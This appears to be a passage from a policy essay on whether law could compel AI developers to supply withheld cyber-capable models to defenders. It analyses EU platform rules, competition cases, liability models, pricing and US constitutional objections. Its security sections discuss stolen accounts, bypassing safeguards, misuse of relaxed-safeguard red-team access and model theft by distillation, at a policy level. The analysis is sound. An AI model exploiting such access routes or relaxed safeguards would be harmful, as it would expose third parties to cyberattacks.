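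It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the duty covers. The designation is based on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and many ChatGPT conversations don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If regulators accept this, researchers might be able to ask for records of how ChatGPT's safeguards treat different requests, since the Commission's examples of available data include content moderation systems.

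Article 40 would still not give anyone access to a withheld model. It covers data held by services that tens of millions of people use, which excludes a model that a company keeps for its own staff or for 200 partners. It would not help a hospital that wants to test its network. Academic safety researchers might learn something about how the public product behaves, but they could not demand to fine-tune GPT-6 Cyber.

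### What a duty to supply models could borrow

A legislature could copy the division of labour in Article 40. An independent regulator would decide who qualifies, and the provider could object only on listed grounds, and would have to offer an alternative if it did. The first ground, that the provider lacks what the applicant wants, would rarely apply to a withheld model. The second would need rewriting, because it protects the platform's own service and secrets, while the main danger from a cyber model is to outsiders.

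A timetable of 80 working days would not transfer well to frontier AI. A maintainer who applied for Mythos 5 on its release day, 9 June, would have had an answer around 29 September, when Anthropic already had Mythos 5.1. By December Anthropic was aiming to decide applications for its lowest cyber tier within two days. Approvals would have to cover a class of capabilities rather than one model, or they would keep expiring before anybody could use them.

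One reason for such caution is that a platform that sends a researcher a copy of its users' data can't be sure of getting every copy back. The Irish regulator can end access after granting it, as an article on Mondaq notes, but the researcher still knows what they have read. This is less of a problem with a hosted AI model, because the provider keeps the model on its own servers, can watch how an account uses it and can close the account at once. If a provider admits someone by mistake, the mistake is therefore easier to correct, so for lower-risk capabilities a regulator could check applicants lightly and rely more on monitoring.

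This advantage shrinks for the most dangerous capabilities, because a user who has obtained a working exploit keeps it after losing the account, and an attack can be over within hours. The researchers' data is most like the model when it stays in a secure environment on the platform's side, but even then the output leaves that environment.

### Competition law: when a company must deal with a rival

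A provider might already have a duty to supply under competition law. American and European law both generally let a company choose its customers, but make exceptions for companies with great market power.

The leading American case is *Verizon v. Trinko*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2004. Verizon owned the local telephone network in New York, and a telecommunications law required it to share parts of that network with competitors. A law firm that bought its telephone service from one of these competitors sued, claiming Verizon had handled their orders badly to keep customers for itself. The Court ruled that the alleged conduct did not violate antitrust law.

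The Court in *Trinko* distinguished an older case about ski areas in Aspen. The owner of three of the four areas had stopped selling a joint pass with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell its rival tickets even at the full retail price. Giving up sales that had presumably been profitable suggested that the company cared more about weakening its rival than about earning money. The Court placed that case at or near the outer limit of liability. Verizon, by contrast, had never voluntarily sold competitors the services in question, and did not offer them to the public.

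European law set a stricter test in *Bronner* (1998). The publisher of a small Austrian daily wanted a larger publisher to include it in its home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice would find an abuse only if the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the small paper, had no objective justification and concerned a service indispensable to its business. The small paper failed this test because it could use the post, shops and kiosks, and had not shown that a second delivery network would be uneconomic for a publisher comparable in size to the larger one. Skadden's *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* (2025) stresses the Court's reasons for caution, including that companies forced to share with competitors may invest less.

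### The Android Auto ruling

In February 2025 the Court of Justice made an exception for platforms. The case concerned Android Auto, Google's system for showing phone apps on a car's screen. Google had refused to make it work with an app from the Italian energy company Enel that helped drivers find and book charging stations. Google Maps did not offer the same functions at the time, but the Italian competition authority saw it as a potential competitor to Enel's app (Clifford Chance, 2025).

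The Italian authority tried to apply *Bronner*. It treated Android Auto as indispensable because drivers had no convenient and safe alternative at the wheel, according to *Android Auto (C-233/23)* (Castillo de la Torre, 2025), slides in which a director of the Commission's Legal Service gives his personal views. The Court instead held that a company keeps the protection of *Bronner* only if it built the platform solely for its own use. If it built the platform for others to use as well, refusing access may be an abuse of its position, even if the refused app could survive without the platform.

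The company may still refuse if making the app work would compromise the platform's security or integrity, as stated in the Court's press release, reposted in IEU Monitoring's *EU Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), or if it is technically impossible. The lack of a template for that kind of app does not by itself justify a refusal. Clifford Chance's *EU Court Rules* (2025) interprets the judgment as requiring a dominant platform to develop the missing technical information for appropriate payment.

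### Applying the tests to a withheld model

All of these tests first require market power. A plaintiff would struggle to show that Anthropic or OpenAI dominates a market, because both sell strong cyber models and Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models are only about eight months behind. If either company were dominant, the outcome would depend largely on whom it had refused.

| Refused applicant | *Trinko* and the Aspen case (US) | *Bronner* (EU) | *Android Auto* (EU) |
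|---|---|---|---|
| Security company that had access and lost it when the provider launched a rival product | Possible claim if the provider gave up profitable sales | Weak while other models keep it in business | Possible claim |
| Security company that never had access | Very weak | Weak, for the same reason | Possible if the provider built the model for outside use |
| Hospital, utility or unpaid maintainer | Very weak, since it is no competitor | Very weak | Very weak |
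| External evaluator or academic | Very weak | Very weak | Very weak |

Whether the *Android Auto* column applies depends on what the provider built. Anthropic sells access to models that other companies build products on, which looks like a platform. A model that never leaves the company looks more like the Austrian delivery vans. Mythos Preview fell in between because outsiders could use it, but only by invitation. A court might find that Anthropic had opened it to others, or that a short trial with selected partners did not make it a platform.

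A provider's justification would also be new to the courts. Google could cite the safety of its own system, whereas Anthropic would more likely argue that the applicant, or somebody who stole the applicant's password, might attack a third party. Judges may well accept that risk as an objective reason to refuse access, but *Android Auto* did not settle the question. A provider would find it harder to rely on this reason if it supplied one security company and refused an equally safe competitor.

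Competition law therefore offers the least help to the users who most need access, because it protects competition and a user such as a rural hospital does not compete with Anthropic. This also weakens one objection to a statutory duty to supply. Courts hesitate to force a company to share because sharing helps its rivals and so discourages investment, but a maintainer who patches a software library takes no business from the provider.

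The other objection in *Trinko* is harder to avoid. The Court did not want judges to act as central planners who set the price, quantity and other terms of a deal, and somebody would have to set those terms under a duty to supply. The Court also saw less need for antitrust law where a regulator could already compel sharing, so if Congress enacted a duty to supply, American courts would probably become even less willing to impose one themselves.

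Litigation is slow. The Italian authority ruled against Google in April 2021, and the Court of Justice didn't answer the Italian judges' questions until February 2025. That gap is more than five times as long as an eight-month lead over open-weight models.

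## Security, liability and price under a duty to supply

Courts seem unlikely to create a duty to supply, so a legislature that wanted one would have to write the terms and accept the drawbacks. The largest drawback is probably weaker security, because each new recipient might misuse the model or let somebody else take over the account.

### More recipients, more ways in

Suppose thieves take over each account independently with a probability of one in a thousand per year (an invented rate). With 200 accounts, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 18%. With 1,000 accounts it is 63%. Section 311 might create 5,000 accounts, if five developers each had to serve 1,000 maintainers. The chance would then be over 99%, and the developers should expect about five thefts a year between them. Developers can hope to prevent every theft when a programme has a few dozen partners, but they have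 to plan for some thefts to succeed when it has thousands of users.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on AI companies' security, mentions a report that outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. The essay puts the companies' protection at about the third of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, a level that should stop criminal gangs and insiders but not well-resourced states. A state that stole the model itself would not need a maintainer's account. A duty to supply adds little to the risk of such theft as long as the model stays on the provider's servers.

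The House draft would also require a government report, due within a year of enactment, on how well developers protect their models from theft. But CISA would have to issue its rules on access within 90 days (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), so maintainers could start using the models months before Congress learned whether the security was good enough.

The danger also depends on the kind of access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a RUSI paper by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), rates different kinds with the help of 39 experts. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without the access, and a medium rating means the access helps substantially. The table shows part of the paper's matrix.

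| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Bypassing safeguards | Use in real attacks | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending requests and reading answers | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
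| The infrastructure that runs the model | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues rate changing a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, and sending it requests as among the least risky. This helps the case for supplying maintainers, who only need to send requests. But the ratings are indicative, and they cover access by evaluators rather than defenders. Google, which would have to supply maintainers under a broad duty, supported the project.

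The medium rating for real attacks also looks too low for a cyber model with relaxed safeguards. A thief who takes over a Red Team Access account doesn't need to bypass the safeguards, because Anthropic has already relaxed them for the account's owner.

### Controls that limit the damage

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) points out that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. Identity checks matter for that reason, but they don't help once a thief is using a verified person's account. Hurel and colleagues therefore also recommend hardware security keys, logs of each session, access limited to a defined task, and credentials that expire automatically.

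Limiting the task may suit maintainers especially well. If an account can only examine the code of one library, someone who steals it can't use it to attack a hospital's network, but might still find a flaw in the library before the maintainer does. The limit would be harder to apply to a security firm that works on many clients' systems.

Monitoring can offset much of the risk from adding accounts. At the invented theft rate, 200 accounts would suffer an average of 0.2 thefts a year. If the provider took 30 days to close a stolen account, criminals would have an average of six days of use a year. With 5,000 accounts, there would be an average of five thefts a year, but criminals would have at most five days of use if the provider closed each stolen account within a day. A right to suspend accounts immediately may therefore reduce the danger more than limiting the number of recipients, though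 a single day can be enough for a serious attack.

Logs create a security risk because they can contain details of unfixed flaws. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want government agreements with AI developers to protect this kind of data. A law that required logging would need to limit how long the provider keeps the logs and who can read them.

Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for all the technical controls, and the developer and evaluator jointly responsible for almost all the procedural and contractual ones. A duty on the provider alone would leave out the user's responsibilities. For example, a volunteer maintainer would have to report a lost security key promptly, and a law could make continued access depend on doing so.

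### How liability changes the use of early access

Security also depends on how hard defenders work once they have access. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, an NBER working paper from August, models this with a bank and an attacker:

1. The bank's software contains flaws that neither side knows about. Both search for them. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to cause a breach.
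2. The bank gets the AI model first. During this window it can remove flaws before an attack begins.
3. The bank's liability for the harm from a breach determines how hard it uses that time. The more it would have to pay, the more it spends on defence.
4. The attacker expects the repairs and hurries to find a flaw before the bank removes it.

Because of the fourth step, making the bank pay for all the harm can be worse than making it pay for part. The bank spends more on defence, but the attacker hurries, which cancels some of the benefit, so the extra spending can exceed the reduction in expected harm.

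In an invented example, a breach would cause $100 million of harm, and a bank can spend $4 million or $7 million on defence. If it spends $4 million, the chance of a breach is 10% with a patient attacker and 12% with a hurried one. Spending $7 million lowers these chances to 6% and 8%. The attacker hurries only if the bank spends $7 million.

A bank liable for half the harm spends $4 million, because spending another $3 million would save it only $2 million in expected payments. A bank liable for all the harm would save $4 million from the same extra spending, so it spends $7 million in total. The attacker then hurries, and society ends up worse off.

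| Arrangement (all figures invented) | Defence spending | Chance of breach | Expected harm | Cost of extra delay to other users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short window, half liability | $4m | 10% | $10m | None | $14m |
| Short window, full liability | $7m | 8% | $8m | None | $15m |
| Long window, full liability | $7m | 6% | $6m | $2m | $15m |

In the last row, the bank finishes its repairs before the attacker gets the model, so hurrying no longer helps the attacker. Without the cost of delay, the total would be $13 million and full liability would be best. But other users have to wait longer, and at $2 million, the wait costs more than the bank's extra work saves.

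Gans reaches similar kinds of results in a policy analysis that applies when the bank's initial exposure is small enough. As the window lengthens, the best level of liability rises or stays the same, and full liability is best once the window is long enough. If wider availability is worth more, a shorter window and weaker liability may both be justified. Depending on these values, the best policy may be to withhold the model, release it in stages or release it immediately. When search tools improve for both sides, staged access becomes the best choice in more situations, though the window need not get longer.

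Windows may have to be short. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones, so an attacker might soon get a similar model elsewhere. The argument for partial liability is therefore more relevant than if defenders could count on several years.

The model has one bank and one attacker, whereas a duty to supply would cover thousands of defenders, any of whom could lose control of an account. A hospital with hundreds of old, unpatched machines may also not meet the model's condition that initial exposure be small. Some defenders may not respond to liability. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) presents a related model of protecting AI systems, in which a defender may choose to pay for neither finding attacks nor repairing weaknesses. A utility with no money for repairs might do the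 same, whatever a court could later order it to pay.

### Evidence from the first Glasswing partners

There is some evidence that early access gives defenders useful time. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 large American organisations in Project Glasswing, including Anthropic, with Chinese and Russian technology firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the excluded firms, the American group more than doubled the number of flaws it disclosed. It fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

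Mosk found no sign that attackers exploited the additional flaws, although publishing them could have given attackers more to work with. The share of the group's flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the share fell because disclosures rose. For example, if attackers exploit 14 flaws both when 1,000 are disclosed and when 2,500 are, the share drops from 1.4% to about 0.6%.

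The benefit may also have reached companies without access. Independent researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. A provider could therefore help some excluded firms by supplying large ones, which slightly weakens the case for supplying everyone.

Mosk's results come from some of the world's best-staffed software companies, so they are weak evidence of what an unpaid maintainer would achieve. Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the patches.

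Another theoretical paper, *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), suggests that providers often have their own reasons to give defenders a head start. In 80–95% of its simulated cases, the provider's best choice was to release the model to defenders first. A patch takes more steps than an attack, so equal access to a better model speeds up the attacker more. The inputs came partly from language models' estimates, so the percentages are not a forecast of what providers will do. A policy problem also remains, because delay may harm a provider more or less than it harms society.

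### Who pays when a compelled user does harm

Gans's model deals with a defender who fails to stop an attack. A duty to supply also raises the question of who pays if the defender, or someone using the defender's account, carries out an attack with an AI model that the provider didn't want to supply.

American law on abnormally dangerous activities supports making the provider pay. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite has to compensate an injured neighbour even after taking reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing frontier AI to such activities. The comparison is less convincing when the law compels the provider to serve a user, because the provider can't choose whom to trust. The provider did choose to build the model, but if it were liable for everything these users did, it would have a strong reason to impose controls so tight that the access became useless.

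*Principles for product liability with application to AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the responsibility for deliberate misuse on the user, because people can easily avoid acting maliciously, while a designer struggles to stop an adversary who can adapt to each safeguard. This is fair to the provider, but it may leave victims with little or nothing. If a maintainer with $50,000 in assets causes $20 million of damage, the victims can recover at most 0.25% of it from the maintainer. If an unknown thief used the account, the victims may recover nothing from the thief.

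*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes three approaches to harm from AI agents: ordinary lawsuits, immunity for companies that accept measures such as outside audits, and no-fault compensation. A duty to supply could combine them. The provider would have immunity for admitting an eligible user, but would remain liable if it ignored signs of misuse or failed to apply the required controls. The user would be liable for misuse and for careless handling of the account. A compensation fund would pay victims who could not recover from either.

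Immunity has precedents. FAI's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) lists COVID vaccines and rocket launches among the technologies whose makers have had limited liability in the United States. But someone still has to pay for the damage, which is why a fund would matter. Suppose a programme has 1,000 users and one account theft a year, and one theft in ten leads to $20 million of damage. The expected damage is $2 million a year, or $2,000 per user. A monthly scan with Mythos 5.2 costs $2,880 a year at list price, so in this invented case covering the risk would add more than two thirds to the cost of using the model.

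The law would also need to control what providers put in their contracts. A maintainer with a legal right to access might have to turn it down if the contract could require the maintainer to cover the provider's costs without a cap, as OpenAI's cyber terms do.

### Free, at cost or at list price

Free supply would attract the most users but encourage them to use more than they need. Supply at cost might be a compromise, but somebody would have to determine the provider's costs. Charging the list price is simplest because the price is already public.

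At list price, the hypothetical scan of a large codebase with Mythos 5.2 costs $240. The table compares a maintainer who runs this scan every month with one who runs it once a year. It uses two invented figures, a computing cost to the provider of 40% of the list price and a vetting and monitoring cost of $500 a year per user.

| Annual amounts | Monthly scan | One scan a year |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's total cost | $1,652 | $596 |
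| User pays if access is free | $0 | $0 |
| User pays at cost | $1,652 | $596 |
| User pays at list price | $2,880 | $240 |
| Provider's profit or loss at list price | $1,228 profit | $356 loss |

The occasional user would pay more for supply at cost than at the list price because of the fixed cost of vetting. If a public body did the vetting and monitoring, the provider would make $144 on the occasional user instead of losing $356.

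A large provider could afford some free supply. Serving 1,000 maintainers with monthly scans would cost it about $1.7 million a year, or 0.3% of the $500 million revenue threshold for section 311. But if each maintainer ran the scan every day, the cost would rise to about $35.5 million. A free programme would therefore need a usage limit, and the law would have to specify who sets it.

The best arrangement is probably to cap the price at what other vetted customers pay, have the public pay for vetting, and give grants or credits to users who still can't afford access. Without the cap, a provider could effectively refuse a user by quoting a price they can't pay.

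### Constitutional objections in the United States

A provider could argue that a duty to supply takes its property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that California had taken property by giving union organisers a right to enter farms for part of the year. The provider would say that a duty to supply likewise gives strangers a right to use its servers.

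The government could reply that *Cedar Point* was about people physically entering land, and that using a hosted model doesn't involve entering the company's property. The Court also distinguished the farms from businesses that are generally open to the public. Anthropic and OpenAI already sell vetted access, though not to everyone. The reply would be weaker for a model that a company keeps for its own staff, which section 311 could also reach.

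If a court did not treat the duty as a physical taking, it would normally weigh the economic burden, the owner's reasonable investment expectations and the character of the government's action. Payment at list price would make the burden small. A provider might still object that users could learn its trade secrets, which the Supreme Court recognised as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft through ordinary requests as medium, because someone can use many answers to train a copy. A law could let providers limit the volume of requests and ban such copying.

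A provider could object under the First Amendment that a duty to supply compels it to speak, arguing that its model's answers are its own speech and its refusals are editorial choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media platforms can be engaged in expression when they select and arrange other people's posts. Compensation would not resolve the objection, because the ban on compelled speech applies even when the government pays the speaker.

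The main reply is that the duty regulates whom a company serves, not what it says. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court let Congress require universities that wanted federal funds to give military recruiters the same access as other employers. It reasoned that hosting recruiters did not make law schools endorse the military's message. Similarly, few people would take a private report on flaws in a maintainer's code for Anthropic's opinion. The reply is strongest if the law requires the provider to give eligible users the same service as its other vetted customers, and weaker if the law specifies which questions the model must answer.

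Limits on access also raise free speech questions. In analyzing the draft's implications for free expression, the Cato Institute points to the June export controls on Anthropic's models. If courts treated a model's answers as protected speech, the government could find it harder both to compel access and to forbid it. Congress has not enacted a duty to supply AI models, so no court has directly tested these arguments.

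### The terms that a duty must fix

The terms depend on one another. A short deadline is safer if the provider can suspend an account at once, but an unlimited power to suspend would let the provider undo any admission it disliked. Immunity makes providers less afraid of unfamiliar users, but without required controls it also makes them less careful. The table shows how a law could settle each term and how that compares with the text of section 311.

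| Term | A workable rule | Section 311 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Named groups, with evidence of need and of basic account security | US-based maintainers of critical software who show need and capacity |
| Who vets | A public body or an independent one that it supervises | CISA decides on eligibility |
| Scope | A class of capabilities, the level of safeguards and the permitted tasks, on hosted models only | Access "for cybersecurity purposes", with no mention of safeguards |
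| Price | No more than other vetted customers pay, with public money for vetting | No rule |
| Grounds for refusal | A closed list, such as specific evidence of danger or a government ban | No list; the developer may impose "reasonable controls" |
| Deadline | A fixed number of days until the account works | None for the developer |
| Appeal | Written reasons and a quick decision by someone outside the company | No rule |
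| Suspension | Immediate on signs of misuse or theft, with review within days | No rule, unless "reasonable controls" include it |
| Immunity | Protection for admitting an eligible user, lost if the provider ignores warnings or required controls | No rule |
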